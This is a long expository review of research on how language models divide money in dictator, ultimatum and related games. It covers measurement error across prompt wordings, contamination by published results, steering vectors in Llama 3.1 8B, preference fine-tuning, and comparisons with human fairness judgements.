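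To learn about other wordings, a researcher has to try some. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of variation. Let *B* be the variance of the average offer from one wording to another, and *W* the variance among replies to the same wording. With *n* wordings and *K* replies to each, the standard error of the overall average is

SE = √[(*B* + *W*/*K*)/*n*]

Adding wordings reduces both terms, while adding replies to the same wordings reduces only the second. Suppose the average offer has a standard deviation of $1 across wordings, and replies to the same wording have a standard deviation of $1.50. Then *B* is 1 and *W* is 2.25.

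| Design | Total replies | Standard error if all replies were independent | Actual standard error across wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 100 replies | 100 | $0.15 | $1.01 |
| 10 wordings, 10 replies each | 100 | $0.18 | $0.35 |
| 10 wordings, 100 replies each | 1,000 | $0.06 | $0.32 |
| 100 wordings, 1 reply each | 100 | $0.18 | $0.18 |

With a single wording, the usual calculation understates the true uncertainty by a factor of about seven. The researcher couldn't detect this from the data, because *B* can't be estimated from one wording. Using ten wordings with ten replies each, as in Einwiller and colleagues' experiment, reduces the standard error to 35 cents. Ten times as many replies to the same wordings would reduce it by only another three cents.

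*GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, expresses the same correction as a design effect, 1 + ρ(*K* − 1), where *K* is the number of replies per wording and ρ is the share of total variance that lies between wordings. Here ρ is 1/3.25, or about 0.31. With ten replies per wording, the variance of the average is about 3.8 times as large as it would be if the replies were independent, so the 100 replies give an average about as precise as 27 independent replies would.

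Corrections can be much larger in practice. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all the replies to them as one unit. In one of its measurements, counting every reply separately would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

Miller's formula assumes that the wordings are a random sample. Researchers usually write them by hand, so the standard error applies only to similar wordings and not, for example, to Cook and colleagues' currency-trading version of the game. A precise average can also be wrong about people, because collecting more replies does not remove bias. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) points out that models make it cheap to collect many measurements but may add a bias of their own.

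Testing a single wording is sometimes enough. For example, a company that always uses the same prompt can learn how its chatbot will respond by collecting many replies to that prompt. But it is a mistake to present the result as a property of the model, or of language models in general.

General claims require many models as well as many wordings. Lin would treat results from fewer than five models as essentially descriptive. According to *GYROval*, tests designed to produce false positives 5 per cent of the time can produce them 8 to 12 per cent of the time when they compare 11 to 20 models. Models from the same developer may also share training text and methods, so ten models can provide much less evidence than ten independent ones would.

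Researchers can compare games more precisely by using the same wordings in each. For example, they can test whether a right to reject raises offers by subtracting the average dictator offer from the average ultimatum offer for each wording, then averaging those differences. If the average offers vary equally across wordings in both games and have a correlation of 0.5, the estimated difference has half the variance it would have with unrelated wordings.

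Lowering the temperature is a poor way to get steadier results. Suppose a model offers either $5 or nothing, and the chance of $5 is 60 per cent under one wording and 40 per cent under another. The average offers are $3 and $2. If each offer depends on a single token, then at a temperature of zero the model always offers $5 under the first wording and nothing under the second. Replies to the same wording no longer vary, but the gap between the wordings has grown from $1 to $5. Miller therefore advises against changing the temperature unless the researcher wants to study the model at the new setting.

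### When one detail changes others

In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) found a problem in simulated shopping that using more wordings would not solve. They asked GPT-4o mini to act as a customer and decide whether to buy each of 40 grocery products, at prices from zero to twice the normal price. They also surveyed about 1,000 people. As the price rose, people became less likely to buy, but the model first became more likely to buy and then less likely.

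Gui and Toubia asked the model to fill in details that the prompt had left out. When the prompt gave a higher price, the model gave higher figures for what the customer had paid last time, what a competing brand cost and how many days remained before the product expired. These guesses are reasonable, because such details often go together in real shops, but an experiment on the effect of price should hold them constant.

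Gui and Toubia trace the problem to an ambiguous prompt. "The price is $8" could mean that a researcher has set the price at $8, or that the customer is in a shop where it happens to be $8. The two readings may have different correct answers, and when they do, even a perfect model could not get both right from the same prompt.

The money-splitting games may have the same problem. $10,000 might suggest an inheritance or a business deal, while $10 suggests a laboratory game. If the model then offers a smaller share of the larger sum, the reason may be the implied setting rather than the stakes. People also read meaning into changes in a game, but a larger sum does not change their income or personal history.

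Adding missing details to the prompt helps only up to a point. When Gui and Toubia stated the price of a competing drink, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the other drink. Real customers are less attentive and care about more than price. In another test, the average error in the predicted chance of a purchase was 0.23 when the prompt included demographic details. It fell to 0.10 when they added a measure of how readily each person spends money, but rose to 0.19 when they added more psychological measures.

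They propose telling the model about the design instead. Their revised prompt states that the price is drawn at random from a given range, and that the customer sees only one price and doesn't know it was drawn at random. This reduced GPT-4o mini's average error from 0.53 to 0.40. Every model they tested improved, by between 1 per cent and more than 60 per cent.

However, the revised prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to "an expert in predicting customer behavior", so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from disclosing the design.

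*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) gives the opposite advice, that models should not be able to identify the hypothesis or the design. A model that recognises a famous experiment may give the answer it learned from the literature. Double-blind dictator games address a similar concern.

Gui and Toubia's proposal is easier to defend when the aim is to predict people, because researchers can check the predictions against human choices. A researcher who wants to know how the model itself divides money has no such check. She could disclose the range of sums without stating a hypothesis, but including "the sum was drawn at random from $10 to $10,000" in the prompt could easily reveal to the model that the experiment is about stakes.

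*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* uses a design that could test this objection. Some of its prompts name the experiment and others present the same task as a routine exercise, each with both familiar and invented content. In a dictator game, a researcher could also vary disclosure and the model's role independently, to separate the two changes that Gui and Toubia made together. If disclosure moved offers towards published results only when the game was familiar, recall would be a likely explanation.

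### What a study should report

Both Lin and *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommend reporting standards for research with language models. Applied to dictator and ultimatum games, they suggest the following minimum:

- **Prompts:** the full text of every prompt, including the system prompt and any wordings that the researchers tried and abandoned. The text should make clear who is playing, who receives the money and what the model learns about payment or the design.
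- **Model and settings:** the exact version, the date and the temperature. Developers can change a model without changing its name, and Lin cites a study that found substantial differences between GPT-4's performance in March and June 2023.
- **Replies:** the number of wordings, the number of replies to each and the reason for choosing those numbers. Readers need the distribution of offers for each wording, since an overall average can hide a model that gives half under one and nothing under another.
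- **Exclusions:** how many replies the researchers discarded and why, together with a check that the model understood the payoffs.
- **Uncertainty:** a standard error calculated across wordings, or a plain statement that the result applies to one prompt. Studies that compare models should also say whether their conclusions extend beyond the models tested.
- **Data and code:** the raw replies and the program that extracted the offers, so that others can check the results and repeat the experiment with newer models.

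## Recalled result, learned norm or general disposition

Even a carefully reported offer can have several explanations. A model that shares money equally may be repeating results from published experiments, following a norm it learned from ordinary writing, or giving the kind of answer that assistant training rewarded. It may also have a general disposition to avoid unequal outcomes, which would affect its answers in situations unlike any in its training text. Only the first explanation depends on contamination, the presence of a test or its published results in a model's training data.

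Some of these explanations can be true together. Recall, learned norms and assistant training are possible sources of a model's offer, while calling the behaviour a general disposition is a claim about how widely it extends. A model could have acquired such a disposition from ordinary text or from assistant training, so evidence that it has one does not show where it came from.

### What each explanation predicts

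An even split in the ordinary dictator game can't show which of the four explanations is right, because all four predict it. Suppose a researcher thinks that recall and a general disposition are equally likely, and that either would lead the model to give half 80 per cent of the time. After seeing the model give half, she should still think they are equally likely. To tell them apart, she needs situations in which they predict different offers.

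| Explanation | Unfamiliar game | Familiar game in disguise | Before and after assistant training | Changed payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of experiments | No particular reason for a fair offer | Offers change if the disguise prevents recognition | Already present before | Offers stay near published figures |
| Norm from ordinary text | Fair if the situation resembles everyday sharing | Offers follow the norms of the new setting | Already present before | Depends on the norm: "half each" or "equal outcomes" |
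| Assistant training | The kind-sounding answer, if there is one | Little change if the kind answer is still obvious | Appears or grows afterwards | Generous gifts, whatever their effect |
| General disposition | The same trade-off between money and equality | Little change if the payoffs are the same | No prediction | Gifts adjust as one pair of α and β implies |

Changing the payoffs gives the sharpest numerical predictions. Suppose the model has ten tokens, each worth $1 if kept and $3 if given away, and the recipient already has $6. Giving one token leaves both with $9, and a player with a β above 0.25 would give exactly one. A model that had learned to give half would give five, leaving itself with $5 and the recipient with $21. A model that repeated the average gift from the human literature would give about three. But a model could also give one token because it had learned from ordinary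 text that outcomes should be equal, so the test is better at distinguishing a fixed rule from concern about outcomes than at showing where that concern came from.

Disguised games are harder to interpret. Models offered less when Cook and colleagues presented the games as currency trading, which also seemed to stop the models from citing the academic literature. The lower offers could mean that models rely on recalled results in the undisguised games, but they could also reflect ordinary norms, since few people expect a currency trader to give money away.

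### Whether models recognise the game

Disguising a dictator game, for example by making it about leftover yen, may not prevent recall, because the disguised game is in effect a paraphrase of the original. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025), a study of programming tests, distinguishes exact leakage, where a test item appears word for word in the training data, from semantic leakage, where an item with the same meaning appears. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) warns that paraphrased or translated items can escape the usual filters and still raise a model's score, and cites audits that found leakage of 1 to 45 per cent across popular question-answering tests.

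Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argued that contamination undermines social experiments with language models in general. They were criticising a "naming game" experiment by Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli. Two players each pick a word or letter from a list. In one version, both gain 100 points if they match and lose 50 if they don't. Players then change partners, and over many rounds the whole population tends to settle on the same choice. Flint Ashery and colleagues interpreted this as a social convention emerging without central direction.

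Barrie and Törnberg replied that the models might simply have learned how such games turn out. They described the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the set-up resembled any known theory, what a player should do after a match, and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and gave the best move, and many, though fewer, predicted the final outcome. The behaviour could therefore come from interaction between the players or from knowledge of published research, and the experiment couldn't distinguish the two.

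In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), the original researchers argued that no published result could tell a model which word to choose, because all the words were equally good. They also asked several models whether the models were playing against one opponent or a population, and every reply assumed one opponent. The models recommended sticking with the first word that worked, but if every player had followed that advice rigidly, different pairs would have settled on different words and the population would never have agreed. Small groups that insisted on a different word could also overturn an established convention, which is hard to explain if the models were recalling a fixed outcome.

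These are strong points about the naming game, but they don't apply to the ultimatum game. Flint Ashery and colleagues say they chose a coordination game partly because the ultimatum game has a well-known human outcome. In their informal tests in early 2024, most models, when asked, gave the existing literature as the basis for their ultimatum choices. The tests were unsystematic and the models are now old, but the concession is notable because the researchers were defending experiments with language models.

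Flint Ashery and colleagues also point out that recognising a game does not prove that a model uses stored information about it. The instructions in the prompt might override that information, and the model's stated reasons can't show whether it used that information.

Araujo and Uhlig think copying plays little part in the results they collected. The variety of offers is some evidence for this, since their six models' average offers were too far apart for every model to have copied the human results. However, papers on the ultimatum game usually begin with the prediction that selfish players will offer almost nothing, then report that people offer much more. A model that offers 1 per cent could therefore be recalling the theory, and one that offers half could be recalling the experiments. Only offers far from both, such as Llama 3.3's $9 out of $10, clearly fall outside what copying the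 literature would produce.

Barrie and Törnberg conclude that the problem may be intractable unless researchers control the training data. *Position* (2023), a critique of common claims about language models, similarly argues that to show a model did not learn something from its training data, researchers must show that the data contained nothing it could have learned it from. Hardly anyone can do this for a commercial model. But a researcher who wants to know whether recall explains a particular offer can more easily test whether the model behaves differently when the game is less familiar.

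### A less familiar game

*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison for strategic reasoning, using the 11–20 game that Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 2012. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20. Someone who expects her opponent to ask for 20 should ask for 19 and collect 39. If she expects her opponent to reason that way, she should ask for 18, and so on. The number she chooses suggests how many steps ahead she is thinking.

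The 108 people in the original experiment typically chose 17, three steps below 20. Gao and colleagues ran the game 1,000 times with each of eight models from early 2024. Apart from GPT-3.5, the more advanced models mostly chose 19 or 20. Yet earlier studies had found that models reasoned at least as deeply as people in the "beauty contest", a much better-known game in which players try to guess a fraction of the average guess.

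To check whether familiarity could explain the difference, Gao and colleagues asked each model 100 times to reproduce the instructions for both games. The models were right 75 to 100 per cent of the time for the beauty contest, in which they had appeared human, but almost never for the 11–20 game, in which they had not.

Recall predicts this result, but the comparison covers only two games, which differ in more than how well known they are. Some models also misread the rules of the 11–20 game. For example, two versions of Claude 3 sometimes treated the bonus as a reward for asking for one shekel more than the opponent. A model may therefore do badly in the unfamiliar game because it misread the rules, even if it didn't rely on memory in the familiar one. A model that fails to recite the instructions may also still have seen them.

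Gao and colleagues also deliberately gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 access to the original paper. This moved the models' choices closer to people's, though significant differences remained. When the researchers trained GPT-4o on the published choices and the reasons people had given for them, they could no longer statistically distinguish its choices from the human ones. A model can therefore match published results closely just because it was exposed to them, so a close match is weak evidence of how it would play another game.

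The 11–20 game does not measure fairness, because there is no sum to share, but Claude 3 Opus sometimes explained a high request as a way to be fair to the other player. Gao and colleagues attribute this to assistant training. A comparable test of fairness would compare a model's choices in a famous sharing game with its choices in an invented one of equal difficulty, and check separately that the model understood the payoffs of both.

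### New games with stated motives

In *General Social Agents*, Benjamin Manning and John Horton tested models on games for which no human results existed yet. They wanted to predict people's choices in new situations, but their findings are also relevant to whether models are just recalling known results.

In five of the six dictator games taken from Charness and Rabin, people were fairly evenly divided between the two allocations. GPT-4o, with no special instructions, chose the same side in nearly every game. On average, the rate at which it chose a given option differed from the human rate by 42 percentage points. Choosing at random would probably have come closer to the human results. If GPT-4o had learned the results of these experiments, it did not use them when choosing.

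Manning and Horton then wrote a prompt that scored an agent from 1 to 10 on concern for efficiency, self-interest and inequity aversion. They searched for a group of three agents whose combined choices best matched people's in the six games. The group they found had these scores:

| Agent | Efficiency | Self-interest | Inequity aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 10 | 2 |

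The average error fell from 42 to 20 percentage points. The scores are not estimates of α and β. Agent A, for instance, gives the highest possible priority to both its own payoff and fairness, and GPT-4o has to reconcile them.

Fitting the agents to six games shows little by itself, because searching through enough prompts could produce a match by luck. Manning and Horton therefore tried the same three agents in 20 of Charness and Rabin's two-stage games, in which one player either picks an allocation or lets the other player choose between two others. Their error was 17 points for the first player and 15 for the second, compared with 52 and 29 for ordinary GPT-4o. The agents with irrelevant tastes did little or no better than ordinary GPT-4o.

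These two-stage games had also been in print for over 20 years. For the final test, Manning and Horton wrote eight new games for three players. In one, the player who decides can take $1 and leave the others 75 cents each, or take 50 cents and leave them $1 each. They preregistered the games, the procedure and the agents' scores before collecting any human data, and then recruited 494 people. On average, the three agents again predicted people's choices better than ordinary GPT-4o, whose error was about 26 points.

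Because the results did not yet exist, GPT-4o could not have recalled them, and Manning and Horton could not have adjusted the agents to fit them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the model can apply a described motive to unfamiliar payoffs. Ordinary GPT-4o was also at least as accurate in the new games as in the published ones. If it had relied on recall, it should have been less accurate in the new games, though the two sets of games are not matched for difficulty.

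But the researchers supplied the motives. An actor who improvises a convincing miser must understand miserliness but need not be a miser. Similarly, GPT-4o's success at playing an agent with an inequity aversion of 10 does not show that it avoids inequality when nobody mentions it. To test whether the model has a disposition of its own, a researcher would have to use its uninstructed choices in old games to predict its uninstructed choices in new ones.

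### Before and after assistant training

The most direct test of assistant training's influence is to give one model the same games before and after that training, but the available evidence is mostly indirect. *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (2023) found that larger versions of GPT-3 were more inclined to act fairly and more often recommended rejecting stingy offers. All of these models had already been trained to follow instructions, so the comparison shows an association with size. Telling the largest model to act as a game theorist significantly reduced equal offers in the dictator game, which suggests that the model could give the selfish answer but did not do so by default.

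*Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) attributes GPT-4o's departures from human play in ultimatum games to reinforcement learning from human feedback, on the evidence that the results barely changed when another model rewrote the prompts. This makes a particular wording a less likely cause, but a norm learned from ordinary text could be just as stable. The experiment can't show which stage of training was responsible without a version of GPT-4o from earlier in training for comparison.

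Assistant training could also affect the variety of offers more than their average. Gao and colleagues cite research finding that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a model's output less diverse. This might help explain why GPT-4o always gave half in Wang and colleagues' dictator games. Suppose that before assistant training a model gave half in 60 per cent of runs, nothing in 20 per cent and everything in 20 per cent. If training removed the extreme answers, the model would look much fairer, though its average gift would still be half.

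A model that has had only pretraining often won't answer a question, so a direct comparison should give both versions of the model the same unfinished sentence. The researcher might write "The first player had $10 and decided to give the second player $" and let the model supply the number. But that sentence sounds like a report of an experiment, so it may encourage recall. The researcher should therefore also try sentences from ordinary life, such as a story about two sisters who find a banknote. If only the assistant-trained version favoured equal splits in the stories, assistant training would be the likely cause. If both versions did, pretraining would be enough to explain the preference.

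### Inside Llama 3.1 8B

Offers alone can't show whether a model relies on the same internal process in different games. In the October 2026 version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues describe looking for such a process in the assistant-trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download.

They first asked the model to divide $100 under two prompts that differed in one word. One began "You are a generous decision maker" and the other "You are a selfish decision maker". The model gave away 49.1 per cent on average under the generous prompt and 22.1 per cent under the selfish one. With neither word, it gave 46.4 per cent. They calculated these averages from the probabilities the model assigned to its ten most likely next tokens, so they did not have to collect hundreds of replies.

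Next, they compared the model's internal activity under the two prompts. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained program that re-expresses this activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to a recognisable idea. To find those most closely related to the difference between the prompts, Zhang and colleagues calculated a score for each feature:

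score = (activity under the generous prompt − activity under the selfish prompt) · *d*

Here *d* is the feature's direction, and the dot product makes the score large when the difference between the prompts points along *d*. They repeated this with eight variations of the pair, which used other sums and words such as "prosocial" and "egoistic". They kept only features that scored highly in the same direction every time, and selected the 2,048 strongest, about one in 4,000 of the model's features.

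They interpreted these features by looking at when each was active and which words it made more likely. For example, one feature promoted "split" and "50", and another promoted "zero". They also sorted the features by the kind of task that activated them. One group of 328 features was relatively more active in multi-step reasoning, such as school mathematics. Another group of 327 was relatively more active in direct judgements, such as whether a film review is positive. Zhang and colleagues warn that these groups need not correspond to slow and fast thinking in people.

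To test whether the features influence the offer or are only associated with it, the researchers swapped the features' activity between prompts. While the model read the generous prompt, they replaced the activity of selected features with the values recorded under the selfish prompt. Replacing the reasoning group reduced the average gift by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the gap between the two prompts. Replacing the direct-judgement group reduced it by 1.0 point, and replacing a random set of equal size from the unclassified features reduced it by 0.6. The reverse swap raised gifts under the selfish prompt. Since the wording had not changed, the change in the features must have caused the change in the gifts.

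Zhang and colleagues also combined the differences in both groups into a single vector and added it to the model's internal activity while the model answered the neutral prompt, much as Cook and colleagues did with their control vector. Pushing the activity towards the generous pattern moved gifts towards half, and pushing it the opposite way moved them towards nothing.

To test for a general disposition, Zhang and colleagues applied the same vector to other games without adjusting it. A positive push made the model offer more as an ultimatum proposer, contribute more to a common fund and send more money in the trust game, while a negative push reduced all three. In the trust game, the model sent 16.4 per cent of the money without the vector, 43.2 per cent with a positive push and 2.8 per cent with a negative one. This is much stronger evidence of a shared internal cause than similar offers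 would be, because an intervention built from one game changed behaviour in several.

What the vector represents is less clear. The paper calls it altruism, but a positive push also raised the model's minimum acceptable offer as a responder. An altruistic responder would accept less, because she values the proposer's money. A norm of fair division or a dislike of being behind would better fit the higher minimum. A positive push also increased gifts in a version of the dictator game where each dollar given was worth $4 to the recipient. A gift of $20 out of $100 would have left both players with $80, so any increase beyond $20 made the outcome less equal. The vector may represent a general tendency towards more cooperative answers, which need not match any one term in an economist's utility function.

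In all these games, the more generous or fair-minded answer was the larger number, so the vector might simply raise any number the model gives. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried placebo questions, which required a number but involved no sharing. One asked for the price of a ball when a bat and ball cost $12 together and the bat costs $10 more than the ball. The vector hardly changed the answers, so it doesn't simply raise every number. But these puzzles are well known and have a single correct answer, and the vector may have less effect when the model is nearly certain of its answer. A further check would be to ask how much the model keeps, since a vector that increases generosity should lower that number.

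The experiment also does not show where the shared cause came from. Llama 3.1 could have formed these features from stories about generous and selfish people, from economics papers, or during assistant training. Meta has published the model as it was before assistant training, so researchers could look for the same features there and repeat the swap. If the swap had a similar effect, pretraining alone could have produced the mechanism. Researchers would still have to separate the effect of economics papers from that of the rest of the training text.

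### Training a preference on purpose

Another way to study origins is to train a preference into a model and see how far it spreads, as Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) did with GPT-4o in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. They worked out the best choices for a purely selfish player and a "moral" player in a small set of games, including simplified ultimatum games. They then trained a separate version of GPT-4o on each player's choices and reasoning.

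The moral player partly asks what would happen if everyone acted as she does. Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull, who proposed this model in 2013, wrote her utility as

*U* = (1 − κ)π(*x*, *y*) + κπ(*x*, *x*)

where π(*x*, *y*) is her payoff when she plays *x* and the other player plays *y*, and κ is the weight on the moral question. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays each player $3, mutual defection pays each $1, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets $5. With a κ of 0.6, cooperating with a cooperator has a utility of 3, and defecting has a utility of 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6. She cooperates, although defecting would earn her more.

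Lu and colleagues then gave the models tasks outside the training games. One task was about self-driving cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save more people. Both trained versions approved of such cars in principle. The selfish version became less willing to buy one when family members would be inside, but the moral version's answer stayed the same. Another task was set in a market with two competing firms. When the prompt emphasised competition, the selfish version charged the price that economic theory predicts for self-interested firms. The moral version charged significantly less, and ordinary GPT-4o somewhat more.

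A small amount of training on solved games therefore affected behaviour in quite different settings. This weakens any argument that an offer learned from examples must be mere recall, since such learning can produce something more general. It also makes it plausible that ordinary assistant training could change how a model shares money, though Lu and colleagues did not test that. Their training data included the reasoning behind each choice, so the models may have learned a way of calculating that they could apply elsewhere. A model that had learned only that people usually offer 40 per cent might not generalise in the same way.

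### Learning a norm and reading the answer key

People also learn fairness from others, as the differences between the 15 small-scale societies suggest. A person can still value fairness if she learned it from her parents and neighbours, so it would be inconsistent to dismiss a model's fair offers only because the model learned a norm from human writing.

Participants who already know the results of earlier experiments pose a separate problem. Suppose Nora and Paul each offer $5 out of $10. Nora grew up in a family that divided things equally. Paul offers half because he read in a survey of ultimatum experiments that this is the most common offer. Nora's offer is a reasonable guide to how she would share a taxi fare or an inheritance. Paul's offer may reflect only what he has read, and an experimenter who knew this would probably leave him out of the analysis.

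Barrie and Törnberg acknowledge that people have this problem too. They cite evidence that economics students are more likely than others to reach the outcomes that theory predicts in coordination games. They also cite the sociologist Anthony Giddens's argument that social science changes the behaviour it describes. But experimenters can recruit people who have never heard of the ultimatum game, and they can pay them. Paul may reconsider imitating the survey because he would have to give up $5, whereas a model gives up nothing by repeating a published result.

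Contamination matters even more when researchers use models as stand-ins for people. If a model learned from published papers that proposers offer about 40 per cent, and then offers 40 per cent, its offer does not independently confirm the human result. A model that had learned only everyday norms could fail to match the experimental result, so its agreement with people would be somewhat informative.

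Researchers with enough control over training could separate the two sources by training two small models on the same text, but removing descriptions and results of money-splitting experiments from one model's copy. Both models would still be trained on everyday writing about fair shares. If they made equally fair offers, everyday norms would be enough to explain those offers. If only the model trained on the experiments made offers like those of human participants, recall would be the better explanation.

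## Which human standard a model should be compared with

Researchers often ask whether a model's offers are "human-like", but the word can refer to several standards. A model might match the average human choice or the whole range of human choices. It might do what people consider appropriate, which is not always what they do. Or it might do what a person would want an agent to do on her behalf. A model can meet one standard without meeting another, so a comparison means little unless the researcher says which one she is using.

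### The average and the range of choices

A model that always gave 28 per cent in the dictator game would match the average in Engel's meta-analysis almost exactly, but hardly any of the people in it behaved that way.

The table compares four imaginary models with an imaginary group of 100 people who have $10 each and whose gifts fit Engel's figures. Thirty-six people give nothing, 17 give $5 and five give $10. Of the rest, six give $1, nine give $2, eight give $3, ten give $4, five give $6, two give $7 and two give $8. The third and fourth columns are based on pairing each of a model's replies with the gift of a randomly chosen person.

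| Model | Average gift | Chance of giving the same amount | Average difference | Replies that would have to change to match the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives $2.80 | $2.80 | 0% | $2.41 | 100% |
| Always gives nothing | $0 | 36% | $2.83 | 64% |
| Always gives half | $5 | 17% | $2.97 | 83% |
| Gives each amount as often as people do | $2.83 | 19% | $3.08 | 0% |

The model that always gives $2.80 has the smallest average difference, although nobody in the group gives that amount. The model that reproduces the group perfectly has the largest, because it often gives $5 when the person it is paired with gave nothing. Scoring each reply against one person's choice can therefore favour a model whose replies never vary.

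The right standard depends on the purpose. Suppose half of responders in an ultimatum game would accept anything and the other half would reject any offer below 40 per cent. Their average minimum acceptable offer is 20 per cent. A model that rejected only offers below 20 per cent would match that average. But a firm that relied on the model would think an offer of 25 per cent was safe, when half of real responders would reject it.

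*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of score can change the result. The researchers used data from 150 people, who each answered ten questions about four pirates sharing ten items of treasure. Each participant took the role of one pirate and said whether their share was acceptable or they wanted to swap with someone else. The researchers then put the same questions to language models. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest, gave the same answer as the corresponding person 61 per cent of the time, and the much smaller Phi-4 did so 67 per cent of the time. When the researchers compared only the most common answers to each question, agreement rose to 68 per cent for GPT-5.6-Terra and 82 per cent for Phi-4.

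Han and colleagues also trained Phi-4 on the human answers. The model improved on some questions, but mainly by giving the most common human answer more often. It therefore matched the typical person better without reproducing the disagreement among people.

### Sharing goods among other people

A model can also divide things among people without receiving anything itself. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave four models ten division problems, most with no share for the model, and asked for the fairest solution 100 times per problem. They compared the models' answers with people's answers in a 2007 experiment by Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe.

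In one problem, three people value four items differently. The table shows four possible outcomes. An outcome is envy-free if nobody prefers someone else's items to their own. It is efficient if no other outcome makes someone better off without making anyone else worse off.

| Value each person receives | Properties | Most common answer from |
|---|---|---|
| 45, 45, 45 | Equal | People (33%) |
| 48, 60, 52 | Envy-free, efficient, best for the worst-off | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (57%), GPT-4o (43%) |
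| 48, 40, 52 | Envy-free, but leaves one item unused | Gemini 1.5 Pro (29%) |
| 48, 20, 97 | Efficient, with the largest total | Llama 3 70B (69%) |

A third of people chose 45 each, even though the second outcome would have given everyone more. GPT-4o proposed the equal outcome once in 100 replies, and the other models never did.

The next table shows how often people and models proposed outcomes with each property across all ten problems. One outcome can have several properties, and "equal" means the gap between the best-off and worst-off person is as small as possible.

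| | Equal | Envy-free | Best for the worst-off | Efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 31% | 44% | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 41% | 33% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 51% | 24% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8% | 39% | 14% | 40% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7% | 26% | 14% | 71% |

GPT-4o was close to people on two of the four measures, but it proposed equal outcomes less than a third as often as people did. Anyone who compared it with people only on envy-freeness would have missed this. All four models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

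The models may have proposed few equal outcomes because they failed to find them. According to Hosseini and Khanna, the models' explanations show that they often handed out items one at a time to whoever valued each most, which rarely leads to equality. For each of five problems, the researchers then gave the models a menu of four or five outcomes, mostly taken from people's most common answers, so that they didn't have to search. GPT-4o chose the equal outcome more than 60 per cent of the time in every problem, and Claude more than 70 per cent of the time in four of the five. Gemini and Llama still chose it less than 2 per cent of the time, so difficulty in finding equal outcomes can't explain their answers.

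Hosseini and Khanna conclude that the menu brought GPT-4o's preferences closer to people's, but this is doubtful for the range of choices. In two of the problems, GPT-4o and Claude chose the equal outcome from the menu more than 80 per cent of the time, while only 33 per cent of people had proposed it in one problem and 9 per cent in the other. Without the menu, these models had proposed equality less often than people did. However, people had to find their own solutions, and they might also have chosen equality more often from a menu.

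The purpose stated in the prompt also affected the models' choices. When the researchers asked for "an allocation" instead of the fairest one, every model tended to maximise the total.

Newer models also judge fairness differently from people when they receive a share themselves. In the pirate problems, most of the models that Han and colleagues tested nearly always accepted an envy-free share, but were much less willing to accept one that met only a weaker standard. People accepted such shares about half the time. When swaps were possible, models made more than 80 per cent of those that would benefit both sides, while people made fewer than half. Most models never made a swap that helped someone else at their own expense, but a substantial fraction of people did. By this measure, the models look less generous than people, although GPT-4o and several others had given more than people do in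 the dictator game.

### What people consider appropriate

*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) measured what people think a model ought to do, which these comparisons don't show. It used Krupka and Weber's method, in which participants earn a bonus for matching the most common rating.

In the first experiment, 1,153 people from a representative UK sample rated all 11 whole-pound ways of splitting £10 in a dictator game. For about half of them the dictator was a person, and for the rest it was a language model to which a person had delegated the decision.

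Both groups rated an equal split as the most appropriate. But on a scale from −1 to 1, participants rated every gift from nothing to £7 lower when it came from a model than when it came from a person. A gift of £4 averaged about 0.18 from a person and −0.03 from a model, and an equal split averaged about 0.78 from a person and 0.58 from a model. These differences are modest, since neighbouring points on the scale are 0.67 apart. Even an equal split received a lower rating when a model made it, so some participants may also have disliked delegation itself. That can't fully explain the differences, since the ratings fell more for gifts below half than for gifts above it.

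The result is harder to interpret because the instructions say that the model "will receive £10" and can keep whatever it does not give away, but not that this money goes to the person who delegated the task. Some participants may have imagined the money going to a model that has no use for it. This could help explain why almost twice as many people gave their highest rating to handing over the whole £10 when the dictator was a model.

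In the second experiment, 1,505 people from a representative US sample rated how appropriate it was to reject each possible offer in a $10 ultimatum game. In one version both players were people, in another a model made the offer for someone, and in a third a model decided for someone whether to accept. The experiment made it clear to participants that the money went to the person the model acted for.

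Participants thought it was about as appropriate for a model to reject an offer as for a person to reject one. They also thought it was no more appropriate to reject a low offer from a model than the same offer from a person. Their ratings differed only for offers of $6 or more, which they considered more acceptable to reject when a model had made them. The average rating for rejecting $8 was −0.41 when the offer came from a model and −0.56 when it came from a person, so participants still thought the responder should accept the model's offer, but less strongly.

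Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people consider it unfair when a model gives away most of the money belonging to the person it represents. That would explain why ratings changed only for generous offers, though participants in the experiment were not asked for their reasons.

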